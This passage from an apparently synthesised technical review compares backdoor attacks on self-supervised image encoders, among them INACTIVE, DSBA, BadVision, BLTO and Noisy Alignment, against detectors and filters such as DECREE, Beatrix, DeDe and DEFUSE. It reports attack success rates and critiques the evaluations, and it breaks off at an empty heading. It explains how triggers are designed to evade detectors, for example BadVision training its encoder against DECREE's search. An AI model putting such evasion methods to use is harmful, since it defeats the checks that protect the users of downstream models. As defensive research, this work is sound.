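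The paper also compares the embeddings using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Over 100 epochs of training, the divergence between clean and triggered embeddings rose from 12.8 to 19.0, while that between triggered and reference embeddings fell from 0.50 to 0.002. Triggered embeddings therefore end up close to the target and far from clean embeddings. DRUPE removes both of these traces, but INACTIVE seems to leave them in place and still evades the detectors. This fits the earlier hint that Beatrix responds to a few very large coordinates rather than to distance in general.

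**ASSET** filters training data by making a model react differently to poisoned and clean images. INACTIVE's designers added their trigger to CIFAR10 images, trained a ResNet18 on the result, and tested ASSET only on that dataset. ASSET caught 7.14% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. INACTIVE's designers report a poisoning rate of 100%, presumably of the target class, since the dataset still contained clean images.

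But INACTIVE's attacker edits a finished encoder and doesn't poison any data, so the attack would never produce the dataset used in this test. The designers don't report whether training on that dataset created a backdoor, or how well their copy of ASSET catches a trigger it is known to detect. The 7.14% therefore shows little about ASSET or INACTIVE.

**STRIP** lays other images over a suspicious input and measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the classifier's predictions. A robust trigger should keep forcing the same prediction, which gives low entropy. The attack's designers plot overlapping entropies for clean and triggered inputs but report no detection rate. They attribute the overlap to the overlaid images destroying the faint trigger.

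STRIP is a weak test for encoders. In *GhostEncoder*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran it against *BadEncoder*'s white square and against patch poisoning, whose ASR they had raised to 82% by using more poisoned data. STRIP couldn't separate clean from triggered pictures for either attack, so evading it here doesn't require an invisible trigger. The researchers attribute the failure to classifiers built on self-supervised encoders giving confident answers even for mixtures of clean pictures.

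Neural Cleanse gave the six downstream classifiers anomaly indices between 0.88 and 1.61, below the threshold of 2. This is weak evidence that INACTIVE is harder to detect than earlier attacks, because the three classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested with the white square also stayed below 2. The DECREE and Beatrix results are more useful, because both methods reliably detect the standard patch attack but missed INACTIVE.

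### Whole-image triggers after GhostEncoder

INACTIVE's 99% attack success rate shows that invisible triggers can work when they are designed for encoders. Feng and colleagues had inferred from their own failed tests of invisible triggers that contrastive learning needs a distinct visible feature. If that were generally true, a detector that only finds patches would miss few effective attacks. Evidence against the inference had already appeared in 2023, before INACTIVE.

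In *GhostEncoder*, a steganography network hides the same text in every picture, as in ISSBA, and the attacker then fine-tunes the encoder with *BadEncoder*'s objective. Wang and colleagues obtained an ASR of 96.6% on STL10 with an encoder trained on CIFAR10, but 11.6% when they instead used ISSBA to poison the training data. They drew much the same conclusion from the poisoning result as Feng and colleagues, but the success of their own attack shows that this conclusion depends on how much control the attacker has.

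GhostEncoder's other results are weaker:

| Encoder trained on | Task | ASR | ASR with a clean encoder | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 96.6% | 8.6% | 76.1% → 76.3% |
| CIFAR10 | Road signs | 65.2% | 4.8% | 81.8% → 64.9% |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 24.4% | 21.0% | 61.7% → 56.0% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 87.4% → 85.0% |
| STL10 | Road signs | 67.2% | 3.7% | 76.8% → 70.5% |
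| STL10 | House numbers | 27.8% | 19.2% | 54.7% → 50.6% |

On house numbers, the backdoor raises the baseline by only three to nine points, and on road signs it lowers clean accuracy by up to 17 points. The attack works well only when the downstream images resemble the training images, so INACTIVE's consistent results across tasks are an advance.

The two papers report different results for the hidden-text trigger. Wang and colleagues reached 96.6% with it, whereas the INACTIVE paper reports about 10% on STL10 for ISSBA combined with *BadEncoder*. The second test used an ImageNet encoder, so the results aren't directly comparable. The strength of the hidden text may also matter, because Wang and colleagues trained a stronger steganography network for STL10 than for road signs and house numbers. They show only example pictures as evidence of invisibility, so it's hard to tell how much more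 visible the trigger is at the higher ASR.

Wang and colleagues also built a modified detector, STRIP-Cl, after STRIP failed. It changes the weight of the overlaid image and counts how often the classifier outputs its most common label. With a CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 as the downstream task, filtering with STRIP-Cl cut BadEncoder's attack success rate from 99.7% to 15.8%, but GhostEncoder's only from 96.6% to 95.3%. STRIP-Cl relies on the trigger surviving under the overlaid image, as a white square does but a faint pattern doesn't. The paper doesn't report STRIP-Cl's false-positive rate.

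The GhostEncoder paper gives weaker evidence for its claims about encoder scanners. It skips SSL-Cleanse's trigger search, assumes that the search recovered the true trigger, and uses that trigger to repair the encoder. The ASR on STL10 fell to 7.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 76% to 24%. This shows that the repair is destructive, but not whether SSL-Cleanse would have flagged the encoder. The paper reports no DECREE score. It argues that GhostEncoder escapes DECREE because its ASR is below the 99% that Feng and colleagues required. But they used that threshold to choose test encoders, and DECREE flagged encoders with an ASR of 93.6% in the adaptive test.

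### DSBA's trigger for each picture

*DSBA*, from March 2026, also trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image. Its encoder objective includes a term that matches the distribution of triggered embeddings to that of clean ones by comparing their means, variances and overall shape. DSBA's ASR averaged 96.0% over nine combinations of training set and task, with a minimum of 93.1%.

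The DSBA paper also reran older attacks. GhostEncoder reached 80.2% on STL10 with a CIFAR10 encoder, compared with the published 96.6%. INACTIVE averaged 80% on the six combinations that both papers cover, compared with the published 99%. The version or settings used could explain the gap, because DSBA's designers had no incentive to tune a competitor and they cite INACTIVE's earlier preprint, *Towards Imperceptible Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, under the name IMPERATIVE. Still, this outside test of INACTIVE's effectiveness did not reproduce the published result.

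DSBA's own trigger is more visible in some settings than in others. The main comparison gives a PSNR of 36.8 decibels, but the breakdown by dataset gives 23.2 for a CIFAR10 encoder with STL10, the paper's stated default. The paper describes a typical limit of 8 levels out of 255 on the change to any pixel. A trigger within that limit would have a PSNR of at least 30 decibels, so the default trigger must exceed it. The training objective allows this because it penalises larger changes but doesn't forbid them.

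The table compares how the three attacks that vary the trigger from picture to picture did against the detectors:

| Attack | DECREE score (flagged below 0.1) | Triggered pictures flagged by Beatrix | STRIP | Neural Cleanse index (flagged above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostEncoder | No score given | No test | Clean and triggered overlap | No test |
| INACTIVE | 0.15 to 0.39 | 5 of 1,000 | Clean and triggered overlap | 0.88 to 1.61 |
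| DSBA | All above 0.1 | 4 of 497, STL10 encoder | Clean and triggered overlap | All below 2 |

Beatrix gave the same strange result for DSBA as for INACTIVE, flagging fewer triggered pictures (0.8%) than clean ones (4.4%) from the STL10 encoder. The DSBA paper attributes the evasion to the match between the triggered and clean distributions, but its ablation doesn't test this. With the matching term removed, the ablation measured the attack success rate, which stayed at 99.5%, and the trigger's visibility, but didn't rerun Beatrix. INACTIVE's paper likewise has no Beatrix result without its Wasserstein term. Both attacks include terms aimed at detectors of this kind, but neither paper shows that those terms cause the evasion.

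### BadVision and training against the search

Vision-language models such as LLaVA answer questions about a picture by feeding an image encoder's output into a language model. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged when they build such a model, so a backdoor in the encoder carries over. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack on these encoders. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as the Mona Lisa, and the model describes any picture containing the trigger as if it were the target. The trigger is one fixed pattern of faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255.

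When the encoder feeds a language model, the attacker can't scatter the embeddings as DRUPE does, because they have to convey the target's colours, scene and background as well as its class. The language model can also receive more than 40,000 numbers per picture, compared with about 512 for a typical classifier. The embeddings of triggered pictures therefore have to stay close to the target's embedding and to each other, forming the dense area that DECREE uses to detect backdoors.

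BadVision keeps the dense area and tries to make it unreachable for a search. During training, a second optimisation looks for noise δ that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings, much as DECREE does, with a penalty if the noise resembles the real trigger. The attacker then trains the encoder to treat that noise as the clean encoder would, by raising

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \cos\big(f(x\oplus\delta),\,f'(x\oplus\delta)\big)$$

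The two steps alternate, so training closes each new shortcut to the dense area that the search finds. Liu and Zhang designed this procedure specifically against DECREE, so BadVision is an adaptive attack in the strict sense.

The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports a DECREE score of 0.220 for the backdoored CLIP encoder and 0.223 for the clean one. Some simpler variants of the attack scored between 0.051 and 0.093, so DECREE would have flagged them. These appear to lack the targeted noise, and some used random noise instead. The targeted noise also didn't weaken the attack. The similarity between triggered pictures and the target was 0.85 for the full attack, and apparently 0.81 when the trigger was optimised but training included no noise. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack lost much of its ASR because it tried to break up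 the cluster, while BadVision only blocks the search for it.

On one set of photographs, LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr, where higher is better) was 91.2 with the clean encoder. With the backdoored encoder, it was 86.6 on clean pictures and 1.6 on triggered ones. The *BadEncoder* attack reduced the score to 3.5 even on clean pictures, so a user would notice it at once. BadVision's ASR was 100% on three test sets and still averaged 94.2% after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean pictures.

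### Outside the search or trained to defeat it

BadVision's simpler variants scored low enough for DECREE to catch them, even though their triggers were invisible and covered the whole picture. DECREE's mask can be a patch, but it can also take a small value at every pixel, which blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. If the pattern is black or white at each pixel and the picture is mid-grey on average, a mask value of 0.063 changes pixels by about 8 levels out of 255. The normalised mask size is then also 0.063, below the threshold. A faint trigger that stays the same in every picture is therefore roughly within DECREE's search space, and the variants' scores of 0.051 to 0.093 are about what this calculation predicts.

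CTRL's fixed ripple should fit into the search space for the same reason. Its score of 0.23 may reflect looser clustering, since DECREE requires an average similarity of 0.99, which a poisoner can't directly enforce.

GhostEncoder, INACTIVE and DSBA change each picture differently. DECREE can't reproduce their triggers because it applies the same mask and pattern to every picture. INACTIVE and DSBA therefore seem to evade DECREE because their triggers are outside its scope, even though their designers knew about the detector. INACTIVE attributes its evasion to its trigger being invisible, but BadVision's variants suggest that invisibility isn't enough and that varying the trigger between pictures matters more.

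Varying the trigger from image to image isn't always enough to evade DECREE either. WaNet's warp also changes each image differently, yet the WaNet-backdoored CLIP encoders in the earlier unlearning study scored below 0.1. DECREE can detect a backdoor without recovering the real trigger if planting the backdoor also made the encoder sensitive to other small changes. Liu and Zhang describe this sensitivity as a side effect of targeted attacks, and BadVision trains it away. Nobody seems to have checked whether INACTIVE's encoders lack this sensitivity or whether DECREE's search failed to find a usable pattern.

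BadVision is the clearest case here of evasion by design, because the ablation links the evasion to the step meant to cause it. The test is limited, however, because BadVision trains against noise from one kind of search, and a defender could use a different starting point or measure of similarity. According to the supplement, ordinary processing of images on the internet may also destroy the trigger.

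An attacker who only wants a model to fail doesn't need a target or a dense area. The supplement describes an untargeted version that pushes triggered embeddings away from their clean positions and from each other. It lowered LLaVA's caption score from 91.2 to 2.4 on triggered pictures, while clean pictures scored 95.6. DECREE's score for this encoder was 0.157.

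## BLTO, Noisy Alignment and poisoned data that resists filtering

In INACTIVE and BadVision, the attacker trains the encoder and can keep adjusting it until the embeddings of triggered images match the target's. A data-poisoning attacker has to finish the poisoned images before training starts, and someone else chooses the training method, the augmentations and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

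The way an encoder is trained can ruin a backdoor attack. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, CTRL's ripple trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.6% on ImageNet-100 with the usual augmentations, but 1.0% when training also blurred the pictures. Contrastive training also pushes different pictures apart, an effect called uniformity. This separates the poisoned pictures from each other, although the attacker needs them to stay together near the target class. Long training can undo an attack that worked at first. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, the ASR of the patch attack CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined.

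Published attack success rates for the same poisoning attack differ widely. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.5% for Saha and colleagues' patch poisoning and 96.2% for its own attack, CorruptEncoder. The Noisy Alignment paper reports 50.9% for patch poisoning and 55.1% for an improved version of CorruptEncoder. Both groups used MoCo v2, 100 ImageNet classes and a poison rate of 0.5%, but their target classes and training lengths may have differed.

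### A trigger tuned on a simulated victim

BLTO, short for bi-level trigger optimisation, rehearses the victim's training before the attacker releases any pictures. A generator network g, with parameters ψ, adds a faint trigger to each picture, and BLTO looks for

$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\,f_\theta(t_2(r))\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_b}\big[L_{CL}(x;\theta)\big]$$

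Here x is an ordinary picture, r is a reference picture of the target class, and t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations. D_b is a training set that includes poisoned reference pictures, and L_CL is the ordinary contrastive loss. The constraint requires f to be an encoder that normal training on the poisoned data would produce. The attacker alternates between training this simulated encoder and improving the trigger, so the trigger has to keep working as the encoder changes.

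The generator can change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. With a poison rate of 1% and a trigger tuned on SimSiam, the BLTO paper reports these ASRs:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The attack needs as high a poison rate as CTRL. It still worked after blurring, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1% on ImageNet-100. The ASR was lower, at 82.7%, with a vision transformer.

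Without the rehearsal, the ASR on CIFAR10 fell to 72.0% with SimCLR, 60.1% with BYOL and 17.4% with SimSiam. But the attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's method correctly. Against BYOL, a trigger tuned on SimSiam had an ASR of 94.8%, compared with only 76.4% for one tuned on BYOL itself.

The paper also tests BLTO on MoCo, but the table of MoCo results and a table on SimCLR's temperature, the constant τ in its loss, seem to have each other's contents. As printed, a MoCo encoder without a backdoor has an ASR of 90.9%. With the contents switched back, BLTO has an ASR of 81.9% on MoCo, and the result at the default temperature exactly matches the main SimCLR result.

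### How much of BLTO is a backdoor

In the Noisy Alignment paper's rerun of BLTO on CIFAR10, the trigger had an attack success rate of 80% to 90% on encoders trained without any poisoned data. Poisoning raised the rate to about 99%, a gain of only 9 to 18 points. Most of the effect came from an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that makes an ordinary network misclassify it.

On ImageNet-100, the trigger's success depended more on the poisoned data. The attack success rate ranged from 32% to 78% across four training methods, and subtracting the clean encoders' rate left 23% to 47%. These results are far below the published 96% to 100%, but the retest used half the poison rate.

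The BLTO paper reports an ASR of about 10% for clean CIFAR10 encoders. This would contradict the retest if it was measured with BLTO's trigger, but the paper doesn't specify which trigger was used. Its repair experiments fit the retest better. Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one, had nearly eliminated Saha and colleagues' backdoor. It lowered BLTO's ASR only from 90.3% to 81.1%, even with the whole clean CIFAR10 training set. If clean encoders already respond to the trigger, the new encoder will too.

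This also affects how to interpret BLTO's results against detectors. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 1.34 and SSL-Cleanse 1.56, both below the threshold of 2, and DECREE's masks were above 0.1 for the SimCLR and BYOL encoders. These tools look for an abnormality in the encoder, which may be slight on CIFAR10. BLTO's designers also wrote their own version of SSL-Cleanse, whose code was not public, and didn't report how their version performed on an easier attack.

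ASSET, the data filter that INACTIVE's designers also tried, caught 27 of BLTO's 501 poisoned pictures (5.4%) and would have deleted nearly 16,000 clean ones (32.2%). This test used the data that the attack actually produces, which INACTIVE's test did not. Neither test includes a result for a simpler trigger, so part of the failure here could come from adapting ASSET to this setting.

### Two regions that random crops pair

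CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment exploit random cropping, whereas BLTO's trigger only has to survive it. In CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues paste an object from the target class and a patch trigger into an unrelated background picture. If one crop contains part of the object and the other contains the trigger, training pulls their embeddings together as two views of the same picture. With three reference objects and 650 poisoned pictures, the ASR ranged from 72.1% to 96.2% across four downstream tasks.

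Noisy Alignment replaces the background with a second picture. One region of the poisoned picture holds a reference image of, say, a truck, and the other holds a triggered image of something else, such as a panda. The attacker wants the two crops, V₁ and V₂, to fall into different regions, so the designers choose the layout that maximises

$$\Pr\big(p\subseteq V_1\subseteq x\oplus p,\;\; V_2\subseteq r,\;\; V_1\cap V_2=\varnothing\big)$$

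where p is the trigger, x ⊕ p the triggered panda and r the truck. Training then rewards the encoder for ignoring the panda whenever the trigger is present. *BadEncoder* imposes the same association directly, through its loss.

The designers explain the benefit by splitting the triggered picture's embedding v into a part along the reference's embedding u, with length α, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The similarity is then

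$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

They argue that earlier poisoning attacks increase α but don't do enough to shrink v⊥, which contains the panda. The formula can't show this, because cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of α to the length of v⊥. For an embedding of length 1, increasing a positive α automatically shrinks v⊥.

An experiment on CLIP supports the idea better. Poisoned pictures that already showed the target class gave an ASR of 87.1%, while triggered pictures of other things, with the same kind of caption, gave 100%. The attacker poisoned 250 of the 50,000 pictures.

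The Noisy Alignment paper reports these ASRs on ImageNet-100, where 650 poisoned pictures make up 0.5% of the data:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch poisoning (Saha and colleagues) | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder, improved version | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
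| *BadEncoder*, with control of training | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment still depends heavily on the training method. With SimSiam it matches an attacker who controls training, but with SimCLR it falls 30 points short, and with BYOL it barely beats the simple patch. On MoCo v2, its attack success rate is above 50% even at a poison rate of 0.2%.

The comparison with CorruptEncoder isn't entirely fair. Noisy Alignment used as many reference images as poisoned images, about 650, while CorruptEncoder used its original small set. Adding reference images helped Noisy Alignment on CIFAR10 up to about 1,000, so some of its lead may come from having more examples of the target class.

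On CIFAR10, its ASR was between 72.6% and 85.6%. The paper again gives the poison rate as 0.5%, but it used about 2,500 poisoned images out of 50,000, which is 5%. An attacker would find it much harder to get that many images into a dataset.

### What the filters and detectors found

With MoCo v2, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images from the poisoned ImageNet-100 data, roughly 30% of the dataset. This caught 46.3% of the poisoned images, while removing 30% of the dataset at random would have caught about 30% of them. Fewer than 1% of the removed images were poisoned.

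The trigger in this test was a 50 × 50 patch, the kind PatchSearch looks for. The attack likely escaped because each poisoned picture also contains a real picture of the target class, which PatchSearch may cut out instead of the trigger. An attacker could also avoid patches altogether, since a faint whole-image pattern gave an ASR of 88.2%, compared with 82.3% for the patch.

SCAn, a filter for supervised training data, looks for a class whose embeddings are better described as a mixture of two groups than as one. On CIFAR10, it caught 11.5% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam, with almost no false positives. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, it was useless, flagging 3.7% of poisoned images and 4.9% of clean ones.

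Detectors that act after training did better on CIFAR10. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector and training data | *BadEncoder* | Patch poisoning | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE, CIFAR10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Beatrix, CIFAR10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DECREE, ImageNet-100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR10, both detectors found Noisy Alignment more easily than ordinary patch poisoning, probably because it clusters triggered images more tightly around the references. SSL-Cleanse caught BadEncoder but missed both poisoning attacks.

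The Noisy Alignment paper attributes the poor results on ImageNet-100 to the difficulty of detecting attacks in high-dimensional spaces. But DECREE also failed on *BadEncoder* in that test, although Feng and colleagues had detected all 36 of their backdoored ImageNet encoders. The retest therefore can't show that Noisy Alignment itself defeats DECREE. DECREE's recall of 0.99 on Noisy Alignment doesn't indicate useful detection either, because its precision of 0.50 suggests that it flagged nearly every encoder, including clean ones.

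### The price of breaking the pairs

Noisy Alignment also tested a countermeasure against its own attack. If every crop covers at least 80% of the picture, a crop can no longer contain only one of the two regions. This reduced the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%. Without random cropping, the ASR was 0.9% and clean accuracy was 36.1%. The encoder learns largely by matching different parts of a picture, so restricting or removing random crops lowers accuracy by more than most trainers would probably accept.

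Zhang and colleagues had already found a less demanding way to break the pairs. Their localized cropping takes the second crop from a slightly enlarged area around the first, so the two crops usually show the same region. Against CorruptEncoder, it cut the ASR from 89.9% to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.2% to 56.3%. It should also work against Noisy Alignment, which needs crops that don't overlap, although crops near the border between the two regions could still connect them.

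A loss of five points is substantial for a trainer who doesn't know whether her data is poisoned. If she has clean images, distillation may reduce accuracy less. When clean images equal to 20% of the training set were available, distillation reduced CorruptEncoder's ASR to 1.0% and left clean accuracy at 58.7%. With only 5%, accuracy fell to 49.4%. Distillation also brought Noisy Alignment's ASR below 1%, again with a marked loss of accuracy.

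Neither cropping rule is likely to stop BLTO, because its trigger covers the whole image and appears in every crop. Saha and colleagues' attack may also work despite these rules, since it worked best when both views contained the patch.

### Why defences for supervised models transfer badly

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* offers a general explanation for such failures. In supervised training, a poisoned picture has a label, so the network can learn "trigger means truck" from the poison and learn what trucks look like from clean pictures. In contrastive training, the network has to learn both from the poisoned pictures, which entangles the backdoor with the normal task.

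In supervised training, the loss on poisoned pictures dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones, a difference that filters such as Anti-Backdoor Learning can detect. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at similar rates. The researchers also counted how many of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class pictures in the embedding space were poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR100, the share was about 31%, similar to the share from the target class itself. In supervised models, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures of an unrelated class.

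Defences that rely on separate groups are then less effective. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SCAn caught 66.5% of supervised ripple poison but 28.0% of contrastive ripple poison. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, eliminated the supervised backdoor after removing about 240 neurons. In the contrastive encoders, it had to remove almost all the neurons because the backdoor used the same ones as the normal task.

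Contrastive learning can't explain why detectors miss some supervised attacks, and some of the evidence points to the trigger or the labels instead. Neural Cleanse also missed the supervised ripple attack, giving it an average index of 1.47. SCAn caught 71.8% of supervised patch poison and 63.3% of contrastive patch poison, a small difference. STRIP caught only 2.4% of pictures with the supervised patch when the attacker had poisoned correctly labelled pictures, but 30.6% when the attacker had also changed labels.

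The explanation fits SCAn's poor results against Noisy Alignment, but not Beatrix's success. Beatrix was also designed for supervised models, yet it detected the attack on CIFAR10 with an AUC of 0.99. A detector that measures density or unusual activations can work even when triggered pictures don't form a separate group, as the density filter's success against CTRL's ripple showed.

On CIFAR10, the retest found that most of BLTO's ASR doesn't depend on learning from poisoned pictures. If the retest is right, even a perfect data filter would offer little protection, because deleting every poisoned picture before training would still leave an ASR of 80% to 90%. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, which removes the channels that can amplify small input changes most, cut the ripple attack's ASR to 14.3% while keeping clean accuracy at 80.4%. But in the BLTO paper, the same method left an ASR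 of 87.6%, and most other pruning strengths that kept accuracy acceptable also left it high.

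## DeDe, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense against the newer attacks

A backdoor works only if a triggered picture gets an embedding that doesn't match its content. For example, the encoder must give a triggered picture of a ship an embedding like a truck's, whether the trigger is a white square or a faint ripple and whether the triggered embeddings cluster or spread out. Three recent detectors look for this mismatch directly. Like Beatrix, they check pictures one at a time while the encoder is in use, but they don't assume that the trigger is small or that triggered embeddings form a cluster.

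Suppose a detector has some procedure h that rebuilds a picture from its embedding. If an attack works perfectly, the triggered ship x ⊕ e has the same embedding as a real truck r, and therefore

$$h\big(f'(x\oplus e)\big)=h\big(f'(r)\big)$$

The rebuilt picture shows a truck, and comparing it with the input picture of a ship reveals the attack. DRUPE hides triggered embeddings among clean ones, which defeats detectors that look for outliers but should make little difference here. To evade detection, an attacker would have to keep enough of the ship in the embedding for h to rebuild it, while the classifier still outputs "truck".

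### DeDe and the rebuilt picture

*DeDe*, presented at the CVPR conference in June 2025, trains a decoder for each suspect encoder. The decoder turns embeddings back into pictures. An embedding contains too little detail to recover exact pixels, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original. A picture's score is its reconstruction error:

$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h\big(f(x),\,b(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

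Here f is the suspect encoder, M ⊙ x is the part of the picture that stays visible, and b is a small network that encodes this part. DeDe keeps f fixed and trains h and b to reduce the error on unlabelled pictures. It hides 90% of each picture in training and 99% in testing, which forces the decoder to rely more on the embedding. DeDe flags a picture if its error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

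The designers tested DeDe on 10,000 pictures, half of them triggered. The encoders for *BadEncoder*, CTRL and DRUPE were ResNet18 networks backdoored with CIFAR10 pictures. Two attacks on CLIP used a larger network, ViT-B/16. One was Carlini and Terzis's patch attack, and the other was BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger. The decoder learned from the same kind of pictures as the encoder or, in a second version, from STL10. *DeDe* reports these results:

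| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | AUC | AUC with STL10 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Patch attack on CLIP | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 |

DeDe's detection rate averages 92.6%, and its false-positive rate averages 7.4%. It did worst on BadCLIP with the STL10 decoder, where it flagged 72.1% of triggered pictures and 27.9% of clean ones. With a decoder trained on CIFAR10, DeDe did slightly better on DRUPE than on BadEncoder, which fits the idea that hiding triggered pictures' embeddings among clean ones doesn't help against this kind of detector.

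In every row, the two rates add up to 100% or very nearly. When half of the pictures are triggered, this happens if the detector flags exactly half of the set. The threshold of 1.5 times the training error would do that only by coincidence, so the reported rates apparently come from a threshold set by knowing how many pictures were triggered. A defender wouldn't know that number and shouldn't expect the same rates. The AUCs don't depend on the threshold.

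The designers also ran a test in which only 1% of the 10,000 pictures contained triggers. DeDe caught 98.5% of the triggered pictures for DRUPE with a false-positive rate of 3.1%, 92.0% for *BadEncoder* with 8.3%, and 90.0% for CTRL with 19.3%. At the CTRL rates, DeDe flags about 90 pictures correctly and 1,900 wrongly.

DeDe also needed changes to detect CTRL. The CTRL encoder mapped triggered pictures to embeddings far outside the clean ones, where a decoder trained on ordinary pictures has learned nothing. DeDe's designers therefore added embeddings of random noise to the decoder's training data and hid only 75% of each picture. They say CTRL's embeddings are unusual because it trains the encoder and classifier together, although Li and colleagues designed it as an attack that poisons the encoder's training data. A defender who didn't know the attack would have no reason to make these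 changes, which weakens the claim that DeDe needs no information about the trigger.

### Small triggers and large pictures

The DeDe paper does not test an adaptive attack, but in August 2026 *DEFUSE* found that simply using a smaller trigger weakened the detector on 32 × 32 pixel road-sign images. With a trigger size of 4, DeDe's AUC dropped to 0.824 while the attack success rate (ASR) was still 96%. Larger triggers had similar ASRs and were easier to detect.

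The DEFUSE paper attributes this to the visible patches. If they contain enough of the clean picture, the decoder can rebuild it from them and mostly ignore the embedding, even when the embedding is wrong. A large trigger covers more of the clean content, so the decoder has less to copy. DeDe doesn't assume a particular trigger, but it still detects large triggers better than small ones, the opposite of DECREE.

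They also reran DeDe on 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet images and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which chance is about 0.5 in this test. DeDe scored 0.67 on *BadEncoder*, 0.73 on DRUPE and 0.46 on CTRL. They describe the original tests as using 64 × 64 pixel images, and attribute the drop to the larger size because pixel errors become less informative as images grow.

That explanation is incomplete. The DeDe paper used 32 × 32 pixel images for the CIFAR10 encoders but 224 × 224 for CLIP, where DeDe caught every picture containing the patch attack's trigger. In the retest, DeDe scored only 0.59 on the same type of attack, so something other than resolution must have differed, such as the decoder's training or the attack's settings.

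### DEFUSE compares meaning instead of pixels

DEFUSE rebuilds pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that normally generates pictures from text. The defender replaces the text input with the suspect encoder's embedding, which a learned linear layer converts into four vectors of the kind the generator takes as input, then fine-tunes this layer and part of the generator on clean pictures. The generator receives none of the original picture's patches, so it can't copy them as DeDe's decoder can.

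The rebuilt picture usually differs from the original in viewpoint and layout even when nothing is wrong. DEFUSE therefore compares the two pictures using DINOv2, a public self-supervised encoder, and gives the input the score

$$s(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(\hat x)\big)$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt picture and φ is DINOv2. A low score means that the two pictures show different things, and DEFUSE flags anything below a default of 0.1. The choice of measure matters a lot. When the designers used pixel error instead, the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.689 for *BadEncoder* and from 0.902 to 0.605 for CTRL.

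The main tests used 224 × 224 pictures from ImageNet. The ResNet18 encoders came from SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, whose test set has 5,000 pictures. The others were CLIP encoders, tested on pictures from all 1,000 classes. *DEFUSE* reports recall and precision but no false-positive rates for these attacks. They follow from the other two if half of the test pictures were triggered, as the chance level of about 0.5 suggests:

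| Attack | Encoder | ASR | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged (implied) | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | ResNet18 | 84.1% | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | ResNet18 | 99.8% | 80.2% | 14% | 0.81 |
| CTRL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.6% | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 |
| BLTO | ResNet18 | 87.2% | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Patch poisoning | ResNet18 | 51.2% | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 |
| Patch attack on CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.2% | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 |
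| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.9% | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 |

On average, DEFUSE flagged about 87% of triggered pictures and 17% of clean ones. CTRL had the lowest detection rate and the highest implied false-positive rate. Few operators would accept a system that rejected every flagged picture, because it would also reject roughly one clean picture in six. Lowering the threshold would reduce these false positives but miss more triggered pictures.

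DEFUSE had more difficulty detecting DRUPE than *BadEncoder*, the reverse of what DeDe found. One possible reason is that DRUPE pulls each triggered picture towards the reference it is already closest to, so the embedding may keep more of the original content. The two papers also use different encoders and attack settings, so this is only a guess.

### When only one picture in a hundred is triggered

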